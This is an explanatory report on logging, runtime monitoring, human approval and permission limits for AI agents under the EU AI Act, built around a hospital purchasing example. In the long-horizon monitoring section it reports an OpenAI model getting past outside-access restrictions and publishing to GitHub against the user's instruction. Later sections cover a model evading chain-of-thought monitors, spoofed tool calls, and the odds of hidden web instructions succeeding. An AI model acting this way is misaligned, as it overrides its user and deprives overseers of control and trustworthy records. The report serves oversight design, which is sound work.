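Three articles of the EU AI Act deal with logs. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, they probably do not cover the purchasing agent, but from December 2027 they will cover an agent that ranks job applicants.

Article 12 concerns what a system must be able to record. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, an online copy of the provision, high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. A clerk who types up the agent's decisions each evening would not satisfy this. The system must be able to record events that are relevant to three purposes:

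- **Identifying risks and major changes.** For an agent that ranks applicants, this might include a sudden rise in rejections of older people, or a switch to a different model.
- **Helping the provider monitor the system after sale.** The provider might need to know how often recruiters overrule the agent's rankings.
- **Helping the deployer monitor the system in use.** The hospital might need to see which applications the agent failed to read.

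Article 12 lists the minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that looks for a wanted person's face in a crowd. These logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for other systems, such as recruitment agents.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can set a different period. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers.

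These articles do not mention sub-agents, permissions or the source of an instruction. They also do not require logs to be protected against later changes, so an ordinary text file that any administrator can edit could satisfy the wording of Article 12.

The phrase "under their control" is another weakness. If the agent runs on its provider's servers, the hospital may control hardly any of the logs. If a sub-agent runs on a third company's service, the most important log may belong to a company that is neither the provider nor the deployer of the high-risk system. The hospital's contracts should therefore give it a right to copies of the logs.

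Six months is also short for some kinds of harm. A yearly audit might find an overpriced order eleven months after the agent placed it. Chan and colleagues argue that logs may have to be kept until well after the agent stops running, because its effects can appear late and a user may start a new agent to continue its work. The Act requires an "appropriate" period, which could well be longer than six months, but many companies will probably keep logs only for the six-month minimum.

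In *ComplianceAtlas*, Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026) read the law more strictly and list five common gaps in logging: missing types of event, missing fields, retention under six months, manual or partial recording, and no link to the version of the system. Their required fields are the system's ID, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's ID and any risk flags. These fields are reasonable, but for most systems they are an interpretation of Article 12 and not in its text. The list also omits the parent agent and the permission used.

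*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even good records of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI systems work together. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over who was responsible for what, or to oversight that nobody carried out. For example, the hospital's log shows that the manager clicked the approval button at 09:12:40, but not whether she had seen the price.

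### The missing standards

The EU is relying on technical standards to fill in the details. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues reported that the draft was still confidential and had not yet reached public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of 2026 and had shortened the procedure for six of the most delayed drafts.

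ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, is intended to support the European one. Nannini and colleagues also list its European version as a draft. A company that builds its logging system before the final texts appear has to work from the Act's general wording and may have to add fields later. It can easily add them to future entries, but it cannot go back and record details it didn't log at the time, such as who held which permission.

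### Whether a lawful log can support a legal finding

A log can comply with Article 12 and still not be enough to answer a court's or regulator's question. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) gives a test for whether a log is enough. The test covers yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether an agent had authority to place an order, but not questions about patterns, such as whether a recruitment agent is fair.

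By Janssen's definition, a log answers a question if some procedure can recover the true answer from the log's contents. For example, a supplier relying on an old copy of an agent's spending permission might accept an order at 09:14 whether or not the manager withdrew that permission at 09:10. If the log records only "09:14, order placed, permitted", it is identical in both cases, so nobody can use it to establish whether the permission was still valid.

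Janssen concludes that a log needs two things. It must show which legal category an event belongs to, for example that a file contained protected data. It must also show the relation on which the answer depends, such as where a piece of information came from or whether a permission was in force. He applies this to four questions, which might arise at the hospital as follows:

| Question | What a bare log shows | What the log must add |
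|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the hospital? | The agent sent an email | That the email contained patient data and went to an outside address |
| Could a person have intervened? | The order went through | Who had the power to stop it and how long they had |
| Did confidential information cross a barrier? | One sub-agent read supplier A's private quote; another wrote to supplier B | Whether the message to B drew on A's quote |
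| Was the agent's authority valid? | The agent used a permission | When the permission began, what it covered, and when it expired or someone withdrew it |

This matters for Article 14 of the Act, which requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. Janssen accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty in Article 12. But a log that does not show whether anyone could have stopped the agent is not evidence that effective oversight was possible.

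The argument is sound but close to true by definition. Janssen assumes a log without categories or relations, then shows that it cannot be used to answer questions about them. He concedes that the test would be trivial if companies' logs already contain this information. To find out whether the difference matters in practice, he plans to give the same cases to three panels of experts. One panel will get a plain log, another will also get a record of where information came from, and the last will get categories and relations. He has not yet reported results.

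Some of the missing information is also easier to recover than the test might suggest. If the hospital keeps the full text of an email, an investigator can see months later that it named a patient, even if no software labelled it as protected data at the time. But the investigator cannot tell from the email whether a permission was valid or whether a manager had ten minutes or two seconds to object. The hospital should therefore prioritize recording permissions and opportunities to intervene as they stand at the time of each action.

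Even a very detailed log may not settle the question about the barrier. Suppose both quotes are in the purchasing agent's memory when it writes to supplier B. The log can show that the model received supplier A's price, but not whether the price influenced the message. Janssen acknowledges that his approach does not capture what happens inside a model, or cases where a summary removes the trace of its sources.

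Kainan and Hershman's proposal covers part of what Janssen asks for. When a task ends, software outside the agent signs a statement about the result. For the hospital, the statement would name the order and list every session that contributed to it, with a fingerprint of each session's log. It would also name an accountable owner and could include the tools, the policies given to the agent and any human reviewers. This would make it much easier to trace a bad order to the hidden text that caused it.

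The statement would still not show whether the agent's authority was valid, because the format has no field for permissions. It can record who the reviewer was, but it has no field for how long she had to review the order or whether she could have stopped it. A hospital could put these details in a field for custom data, but other companies might record them differently or not at all. Kainan and Hershman describe the design but do not report on its use.

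### How a hash chain exposes changes

Even a log with every useful field is poor evidence if the hospital or the agent provider can rewrite it without being detected. A tamper-evident log lets others detect changes, though it does not prevent them. Such logs usually rely on a hash function, which turns any data into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces hashes of 32 bytes. The same data always give the same hash, a tiny change gives a very different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash.

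A hash chain connects each entry in a log to all the entries before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || entry_i)

Here H is the hash function, h_i is the hash stored with entry i, and the two vertical bars mean joining two pieces of data end to end. The software computes the first hash from an agreed starting value, h_0, and the first entry. It computes each later hash from the previous hash and the new entry.

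If someone changes the second entry from 400 boxes to 40, the second hash no longer matches. If they correct that hash, the third no longer matches, and each further correction moves the mismatch along the chain until it reaches the latest hash.

Someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute every later hash, leaving no mismatches. The hospital must therefore give the chain's latest hash to an outside party, such as an auditor or a regulator, which can later recompute the chain and check that the result matches. Sharing the hash takes almost no effort and does not reveal the log's contents.

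### Merkle trees and short proofs

A hash chain is awkward for checking a single order, because the regulator needs every later entry to connect that order to the lodged value. If the log has 1,048,576 entries of 500 bytes each and the order is the first, the regulator would need about 524 megabytes and would see everything else the agent did.

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For a log with eight entries, the software hashes each entry, then joins the eight hashes into four pairs and hashes each pair. It does the same with the four results and then with the remaining two, which leaves a single hash called the root. The hospital deposits the root with an outsider.

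To prove that the third entry is in the log, the hospital supplies the entry and three hashes. The regulator then checks it in four steps:

1. Hash the third entry.
2. Join the result with the hash of the fourth entry, and hash the pair.
3. Join that result with the combined hash of the first and second entries, and hash again.
4. Join that result with the combined hash of the fifth to eighth entries, hash once more, and compare the outcome with the lodged root.

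If the two match, the third entry is the one that was in the log when the hospital lodged the root. This is called an inclusion proof, and it grows by only one hash each time the log doubles in size. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, plus the entry itself. The regulator learns nothing else about the hospital's purchases.

A related method, the consistency proof, shows that an older version of the log is the beginning of a newer one. A regulator that received one root in January and another in February can use a consistency proof to check that the hospital only added entries between those dates. Web browsers already rely on public logs of website security certificates, which use Merkle trees.

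*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents a Merkle log for AI agents that run on personal computers. In one test, Zhang recorded five actions and then altered the third directly in the database. The altered entry's hash no longer matched the tree, and the inclusion proof failed. With 10,000 entries, a proof needed 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

The software recorded roughly 400 actions a second, with a typical delay of under 1.3 milliseconds. It slowed down as the log grew, and a test with 100,000 entries was impractical, but Zhang attributes this to how the program loads stored hashes, not to Merkle trees themselves. A hospital whose agent makes a few thousand tool calls a day would have no good reason to reject tamper evidence as too slow.

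### What tamper evidence cannot show

Neither a hash chain nor a Merkle tree shows that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Zhang's program records what an agent reports about its own actions without checking whether the reports are true. If the agent reports that a supplier accepted an order that the supplier had refused, the tree preserves the false report. This is a practical concern. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face that found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

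The hospital can reduce this risk by having software outside the agent's reach write the log. Kainan and Hershman recommend keeping both the log and the signing key away from any tool that the agent can call. The recording software can be part of the scaffold, or it can be a proxy, a program that all the agent's traffic must pass through. A proxy that receives the supplier's reply directly can record it without relying on the agent's account.

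Tamper evidence does not show that a log is complete. A proxy records only the traffic that passes through it. If the agent can run its own programs, one of them might place an order on a supplier's website without going through the proxy, and the log would have no gap to suggest that anything was missing. The supplier's records might reveal the missing order, so regulators have a reason to compare logs from different parties.

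Designers also leave some events out of logs on purpose. By default, Zhang's program does not record actions that it rejects for exceeding an agent's permissions. If a sub-agent with no right to spend money tried to pay 300 times, the log would contain none of the attempts. Zhang argues that the system discourages repeated attempts by deducting actions from an agent's limited budget, and says the program could optionally record rejections. Regulators should make this recording compulsory, because repeated attempts to exceed a limit are among the clearest warning signs a log can contain.

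If the hospital lodges a root at midnight, an intruder at 3 p.m. can still rewrite every entry since midnight without detection. Lodging a root every few minutes would shorten this period. The hospital could also keep two versions of the log and show one to the regulator and the other to a court. The regulator and the court would discover this only if they compared the roots they had received.

### Privacy and deletion

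A detailed log of an agent's activity also records information about the people around it. The purchasing agent's log contains the clerk's messages and the manager's decisions. If the agent can open a shared folder, the log may also contain patients' names. Chan and colleagues point out that such logs may count as personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

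The GDPR generally requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, while the AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. The datenschutz notizen blog post *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* treats the six months as a legal baseline for retention schedules. A company therefore has a clear reason to keep the logs for six months, but to keep them for three years it would need a better reason than possible future use.

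In 2024 Chan and colleagues found that some providers offered business customers language models with no logging of inputs or outputs, though Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours. A hospital has good reason to buy such a service, because it keeps patients' data out of another company's archive. But if something goes wrong, the provider will have no logs to give investigators a month later. It can still monitor requests as they arrive, because that does not require storing them.

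A no-retention contract with the model provider does not necessarily breach the AI Act. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and deployer of the high-risk system to keep logs, which they can do in the scaffold. A regulator should still check that at least one company in the chain is keeping a full record, because each may assume that another is.

Removing an entry from the log looks like tampering, so the hospital can store personal data separately and put only its hash in the log. If the hospital later has to delete a patient's name, the hash remains and the rest of the log still passes every check. The hash should cover a secret random value as well as the name, because otherwise someone could hash a list of likely names and see which one matches. Kainan and Hershman note a similar advantage of their signed statements, which survive when a company has to delete or amend the underlying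 logs.

### Detail, cost and access

Storing text is cheap. If an agent produces 2,000 entries a day at 500 bytes each, six months of logs take up about 180 megabytes, which would fit on a phone. Even if the logs include the full text of every web page the agent reads, storage is unlikely to be the main expense. The larger expenses are staff who can interpret the logs and the damage if someone steals them.

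According to Chan and colleagues, a log can contain high-level summaries, a sample of actions, only actions above a certain importance, or everything. The hospital could record every order, payment, email and approval in full, and only summarise routine price checks. However, a summary could have left out the hidden text in the €9 gloves example, which was in a routine price check. A sensible compromise is to keep the full pages for a few weeks and the summaries for longer. Sampling is a poor choice for orders because the sample may not include the order a regulator asks about. Driouich and colleagues count logging by sample as a compliance gap.

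Janssen predicts that adding more log entries without categories and relations will bring diminishing benefits, which is untested but plausible. For example, ten thousand extra records of opened web pages would not show whether the manager could have stopped an order.

A hospital can keep a detailed log without showing all of it to everyone. Chan and colleagues distinguish three tiers of access, which could work like this:

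| Tier | What the regulator sees | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregated | Totals, such as the number of orders and rejected payments | Do the hospital's agents often try to exceed their limits? |
| De-identified | Individual entries without the names of staff or patients | How did text on a supplier's page lead to a bad order? |
| Identifiable | Full entries, including names | Did this manager approve this order? |

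They also suggest limiting how many records someone can see, so that anyone who reads the logs gets the least access that serves a legitimate purpose. A regulator might have access to the whole log, only to the results of approved searches, or only to specific records for which it gives a compelling reason. For identifiable records, an independent third party could decide whether the reason is good enough.

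Narrow access lets a hospital choose which entries to reveal. An inclusion proof shows that an entry the hospital hands over is genuine, but not that the hospital has handed over every relevant entry. If the log's entries are numbered, the regulator can ask for an unbroken range, such as 4,100 to 4,130, and check each entry against the root.

Some oversight will require identifying people from the start. Chan and colleagues give the example of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which collects identifying information about traders who exceed a certain volume so that it can combine their dealings across accounts and brokers. A health regulator might similarly need to know that forty orders, each below the approval limit, came from agents that one person had started.

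## Real-time monitoring and human approval

In real-time monitoring, software, people or both check the agent's actions as they happen, and can hold or block them. The aim is to catch a bad glove order while someone can still stop it, whereas a log can help the hospital explain the order after the gloves arrive. Software has to do most of the checking, since an agent can take many actions in the time a clerk needs to read one order.

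### How a monitor handles an order

Suppose the purchasing agent proposes to buy 300 boxes of gloves for €1,755. The scaffold sends the request to the monitor before anything reaches the supplier. The monitor first checks the order against fixed rules, such as that the supplier must be on the approved list and the price must be under €2,000. A classifier, a model that sorts its inputs into categories, then uses the order and the agent's recent actions to score how likely the order is to be harmful. The score would be high if the agent had just visited a web page full of instructions to buy more gloves.

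The monitor lets an order with a low score go to the supplier, holds a doubtful order until someone in the purchasing department has looked at it, and blocks an order with a very high score. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) calls these outcomes pass, steer and block. In the paper's design, steering can also mean reminding the agent of the rule so that it can propose a different order. A block ends the whole task.

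A hospital with dozens of rules needs a way to combine their scores. Kaptein and colleagues treat each score as the probability that the action breaks that rule, and calculate the probability that it breaks at least one:

v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If two rules give an order scores of 10% and 20%, the combined score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. The formula assumes that the rules are independent. Small scores also add up quickly. Twenty rules at 5% each give 64%, so the monitor might stop an order that no single rule would have stopped. The paper acknowledges that current systems often use the scores as rough measures of severity, because nobody yet has enough labelled examples to calibrate them as true probabilities. It recommends first running each new rule in a mode that only records which orders the rule would have stopped.

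A monitor can prevent an action only if it sits between the agent and the tool. A monitor that reads the logs afterwards can only raise an alarm about actions already taken. Monitoring after the fact may still be the best a hospital can do if it rents an agent from a company that shares logs but offers no way to intercept actions.

The hospital must also decide whether the agent stops or carries on unchecked when the monitor breaks down. Kaptein and colleagues argue that stopping is the only acceptable default where regulation requires guarantees. For glove orders, stopping causes little disruption because a clerk can place them by phone.

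### Monitoring without keeping records

Chan and colleagues compare a monitor to the filter in a messaging app, which can delete an abusive message on arrival without anyone storing the conversation. A monitor can likewise read an order, decide what to do with it and discard the text.

Some rules require the monitor to store a little information, but far less than a log would hold. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping a short summary of each task, such as the number of steps so far, the most sensitive data the agent has opened and whether a person has given approval. To enforce a daily spending limit, the monitor needs to store only the day's total.

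A real-time monitor catches only problems it can recognise as they happen. Chan and colleagues consider monitoring most suitable for clear rules, such as limits on tools, caps on usage and bans on sharing sensitive information. A recruitment agent's bias against older applicants, by contrast, might become visible only when someone studies a log of thousands of decisions.

An alert may also be hard to investigate if the provider stores nothing. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, warns that an alert may come without a reason, including when the customer has chosen zero data retention. The hospital would learn which request caused concern, but would have to use its own records to work out why.

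### Violations that appear only in a sequence

Suppose the agent places four orders with the same supplier one morning, each below the €2,000 approval limit. The hospital also requires a person to approve any order that takes the day's spending with one supplier above €5,000.

| Time | Order | Day's total with this order | Rule on single orders | Rule on the day's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:05 | €1,900 | €1,900 | Allow | Allow |
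| 09:20 | €1,850 | €3,750 | Allow | Allow |
| 09:40 | €1,950 | €5,700 | Allow | Hold for approval |
| 10:05 | €1,800 | €7,500 | Allow | Hold for approval |

Without the second rule, the agent would spend €7,500 without anyone's approval. This could happen even if the agent isn't trying to avoid the limit, for example because the stock system updates slowly and still shows an empty shelf after each order.

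An ordinary permission either lets an agent place orders or doesn't, and it usually takes no account of what the agent did earlier. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that may read a database and send emails. Each action is harmless alone, but an email to an outsider straight after the agent has read confidential records could leak them.

The sequence may also be spread across several agents. If four sub-agents had placed one order each, a monitor that tracked them separately would have detected nothing unusual. The running total, like the shared budget for sub-agents, must cover all the hospital's agents, and the monitor must update it before allowing the next order. Chan and colleagues extend the idea to agents with different owners. If several sellers' agents raise and lower their prices together, that could be a sign of collusion, even though no single price change would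 look suspicious.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* reports no experiments, and Kaptein and Khan work for Kyvvu, a company that is developing a monitor of this kind. The paper's main claim does not need an experiment, because a rule applied to each order separately cannot take account of their total. But the paper does not test how often rules on sequences would stop legitimate work. During a flu outbreak, the hospital might need all four orders, which is a good reason to hold the third order for a person to review rather than block it.

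### Why most alarms are false

Harmful actions are rare, so even a very accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a large provider's agents take 10 million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

The monitor catches 99 harmful actions. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900, which is about 10,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is therefore:

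99 ÷ (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, the provider needs about 840 hours of checking a day, or 105 people on eight-hour shifts. These reviewers would find one real problem in every hundred alarms, and would probably start to assume that each new alarm was false. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 harmless actions.

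A second, slower and more thorough classifier can help by checking only the flagged actions. Suppose it confirms 95% of the real alarms and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones.

| | First check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged | 99 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| Harmless actions flagged | About 10,000 | About 100 |
| Share of alarms that are real | About 1% | About 48% |
| Time to review at five minutes each | About 840 hours | About 16 hours |

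Two people could now do the work of 105, but the monitor misses six harmful actions a day instead of one. The improvement also depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. If both classifiers flag the same harmless orders, the second will confirm many of the first one's false alarms. The second check should therefore use additional information, such as the hospital's stock levels.

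The auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks actions in two stages. According to Claude Almanac, an unofficial guide, the quick first stage wrongly flags about 8.5% of harmless actions. According to Anthropic figures reported in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, the two stages together wrongly flag 0.4% of harmless actions but miss 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted.

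In the invented example, a rate of 0.4% would still produce 40,000 false alarms a day. Auto mode can work at that rate because most of its alarms do not go to a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the user gets a prompt only if the agent keeps attempting actions that the classifier blocks. A false alarm therefore usually makes the agent try again instead of taking up five minutes of someone's time.

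### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Like the logging duties, it will cover the hospital's recruitment agent but probably not its purchasing agent. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. They must enable the people in charge to:

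- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

For most systems, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A recruitment agent could therefore rank applicants without a person approving each ranking, as long as a recruiter understood the rankings and could overrule them.

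Kaptein and colleagues regard a monitor that pauses the agent for approval as a direct way to comply with Article 14. They add that sending every action to a reviewer would meet the law's literal requirements but defeat its purpose. Gardhouse and colleagues are more critical and consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people.

Nannini and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results, may teach an agent to evade oversight. They argue that any technical standard for Article 14 must address the lack of oversight when an agent takes many steps alone. Until the draft European standard on logging and oversight is final, a company has little official guidance on which steps a person needs to see.

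### Whether people can keep up

A common objection is that human approval is a formality, because people cannot follow an agent that works much faster than they do. Some of the best evidence comes from Claude Code, which originally asked the user by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

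Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This figure alone is weak evidence that users review carelessly. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests probably concern safe, routine commands, which a careful reviewer would approve too.

A test with dangerous commands is more informative. Hyrax, a website for developers, reports that people blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

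Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which supported its decision to make auto mode the default. Reading a computer command is also different from reading an order for gloves. Even so, the gap is very large. Fatigue is only part of the explanation, because people missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start of a session. Some may have trusted the agent too much, and others may not have understood the command. Chan and colleagues warn that users who lack expertise may not notice when an agent malfunctions.

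People also supervise less as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its models. According to the news site The Decoder, the study found that new users let Claude Code work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users gave it more freedom. The figures don't show whether this is justified trust in a tool that has worked well or automation bias.

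The best reply to the objection is that people need to approve only actions that are hard or impossible to undo. In the same study, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, according to the software company Cosmic. If this share held for a purchasing agent that makes 2,000 tool calls a day, the manager would have 16 requests to approve, few enough to read properly. The number could well be higher, because about half of the tool calls in the study were for software engineering and only 4% were for finance and accounting.

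People also seem to pay more attention when a decision covers more of the agent's work. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but users are clearly not just approving them automatically. The hospital's manager could approve a shopping list each morning that sets the suppliers, quantities and maximum prices. Software would then hold the agent to the list and ask her again only if the agent needed to depart from it.

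This approach works only if the hospital defines "costly" and "irreversible" sensibly. The hospital can cancel a glove order until the supplier ships it, but it cannot take back an email containing patients' names. The hospital also needs the rule on daily totals, because four small orders can cost as much as one large one. The approval request should show the manager what she needs to judge it, such as last month's price and the source of the instruction. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a reviewer who has a lot of text to read and little time may just approve the request.

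### Monitoring of long-running models at OpenAI

OpenAI found that checking one action at a time was not enough for agents that work for hours or days. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that employees tested internally. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, a user told it to post its results only on the company's Slack messaging service. It instead followed conflicting instructions in the task's materials, got past restrictions on outside access and published the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. In another case, a series of steps that each looked acceptable led towards an outcome that nobody would have approved.

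OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user if it detects signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The user can review what happened and let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, because its memory of them had worsened as tasks went on.

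OpenAI tested the monitor by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, though OpenAI gives no numbers. OpenAI judged every action they missed to be of low severity. That judgement is open to question, because one missed command would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop on that machine, and it did no harm because it timed out.

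OpenAI then restored limited access, and in July it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. It had deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious and was adjusting it to interrupt people less often. As in the invented example, fewer false alarms can mean more missed problems.

OpenAI also monitors customers' agents, but according to its developer guide, the monitor runs alongside the agent and does not check each action in advance. It can stop a conversation, but the hospital's order may already have reached the supplier, and stopping the conversation does not cancel it. Automatic stopping also depends on how the customer's software connects to the model, so the hospital should confirm that its own connection is covered. It should also follow the guide's advice to keep human approval for consequential actions.

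### When written reasoning becomes less dependable

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor can read this text as well as the actions. If the purchasing agent wrote that it would place several small orders so that the manager would not see them, the monitor could raise an alarm before the first order, whereas the actions alone might not look suspicious until the third.

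This kind of monitoring became less dependable with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI's model card for Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports "a substantial decrease" from previous models in how well monitors can use the chain of thought.

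OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and it considers Astra better behaved than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but if the system that raised the flags relied on written reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning revealed less.

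OpenAI has responded with more monitoring. It says it now monitors all tool use by Astra's outside customers, and that this takes significant computing power. Since its developer guide lists a type of request that its misalignment monitor does not cover, a regulator should ask exactly what "all" includes. OpenAI also accepts that it needs ways to check models that do not depend on reading their reasoning. Some already exist for simple tasks, such as the hospital's rule on daily totals, which works whatever the model writes because it needs only the price of each order.

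Astra uses looped Transformers, which run data through the same parts of the model several times, so the model can do more computation before it writes anything. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra itself than about competitors taking the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping written reasoning open to monitoring.

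## Refusals and permission limits

When the hospital's agent fails to place a forbidden order, the clerk may see the same short error message whatever the cause. The model may have declined because of its training, a separate classifier may have blocked its output, or the payment software may have rejected the order. A regulator needs to know which safeguard stopped the order, because different companies control these safeguards and they fail in different ways.

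### One forbidden order, three barriers

Suppose a clerk tells the purchasing agent to buy 50 ampoules of morphine from an unlicensed website and to enter them in the accounts as gloves.

The model receives the clerk's message along with the hospital's standing instructions. Its training included many requests for help with fraud or illegal drugs, so it probably refuses and makes no tool call. But if the clerk gives only a product number and a web address, the model may detect nothing wrong and write a tool call for the order.

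The model provider then runs a classifier on the text going into and out of the model. It works like the classifier in a real-time monitor, but looks for content that the provider forbids for all customers. The product page offers morphine without a prescription, so the classifier blocks the tool call. It might also block a lawful order from the hospital's pharmacist, because it has no access to the hospital's licence.

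If the classifier misses the order, the hospital's payment software denies the payment because the website is not on the list of approved suppliers. It does not assess the clerk's motives, so it would stop an honest mistake too. But it enforces only the rules it is given, so if the clerk uses an approved supplier and the hospital has set no limit on drug purchases, the payment goes through.

| | Trained refusal | Classifier block | Permission denial |
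|---|---|---|---|
| What it takes into account | The instructions, conversation and tool results that the model receives | Text going into and out of the model, and sometimes the model's internal activity | The tool call, the agent's permissions and records such as a supplier list |
| Who sets it | The model provider | Usually the model provider | The agent provider, deployer or service operator |
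| How it fails | The model does not treat the request as harmful | It misses harmful text or blocks harmless text | A rule is missing or too broad, or the agent has another route |
| What trace it leaves | A written refusal, or sometimes nothing | A score or block notice, which the provider may keep to itself | The denied call and the rule behind it, if the software logs denials |

OpenAI combines trained refusals with classifiers and later detection of abuse. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read activations, the numbers a model computes internally. The hospital can't inspect or adjust any of this. If it wants its own rule to hold every time, it has to put that rule in the third layer.

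### Why the outside check should decide

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) review 89 sources on how to control what agents may do. They conclude that neither instructions to a model nor its training can enforce a limit. Training makes a refusal likely but not certain, and nobody can prove that the refusal will hold for every possible input. A refusal also leaves no record that a particular rule was applied. They still recommend training as a first filter because it reduces the number of bad requests that outside software has to catch.

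The difference between refusals and permission limits matters most when an attacker can try repeatedly. If a model obeys hidden instructions on web pages only 2% of the time, an attacker who plants them on 100 pages that the agent reads has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), assuming the attempts are independent. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat hidden instructions as a problem of what the agent is authorized to do. A regulator should ask what the agent could do if it obeyed one. An agent that can pay only five approved suppliers might still buy too much from them, but it could not send the money to the attacker.

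The review describes six places where software can check a tool call. They would work as follows for the morphine order:

| Where the check sits | What it can examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The name and contents of the tool call | Misses calls that take another route |
| In the scaffold | The task, the earlier steps and the sub-agents | Works only within that scaffold |
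| Around one tool | The supplier, product and price | Misses side effects hidden inside the tool |
| At a gateway in front of several tools | The agent's token and the account it wants to use | May lack the original task, or the fact that a web page prompted the order |
| Around the machine | Files, programs and network connections | Cannot judge the purpose of an order |
| At the supplier | The hospital's account and the order itself | Often shows only whose credentials the agent used |

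Checks closer to the model have more information about the task, but an agent can bypass them more easily. A check at the supplier, for example, is hard to bypass, but the supplier may not know that the hospital's manager asked for gloves. Surapani and colleagues recommend combining several of these checks.

Regulators are likely to see three weak substitutes for permission limits. Some companies approve a whole account before the agent starts work, when nobody yet knows which actions it will take. Others reduce the number of tools but leave each one with broad powers, so an agent with only a payment tool can still pay anyone. Still others rely on logs, which can't stop a payment that has already gone out.

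The large cloud companies' access controls are better but still incomplete. They can establish that an agent may use the payment tool, but they do not establish that a particular payment is part of the task the manager gave the agent.

One of the review's stricter proposals would require an agent that has read untrusted content to get fresh authorisation before changing anything. This would suit an agent that summarises emails, but it would constantly interrupt the hospital's purchasing agent, which reads suppliers' websites all day and then places orders. The hospital could instead require approval only when a web page would lead the agent to switch suppliers or pay well above last month's price.

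Surapani and colleagues note that the field has no agreed way to evaluate permission systems. They want tests to cover wrongful denials, delays and the burden on the people who approve actions, as well as the attacks prevented. They do not run experiments themselves.

### How providers train refusals

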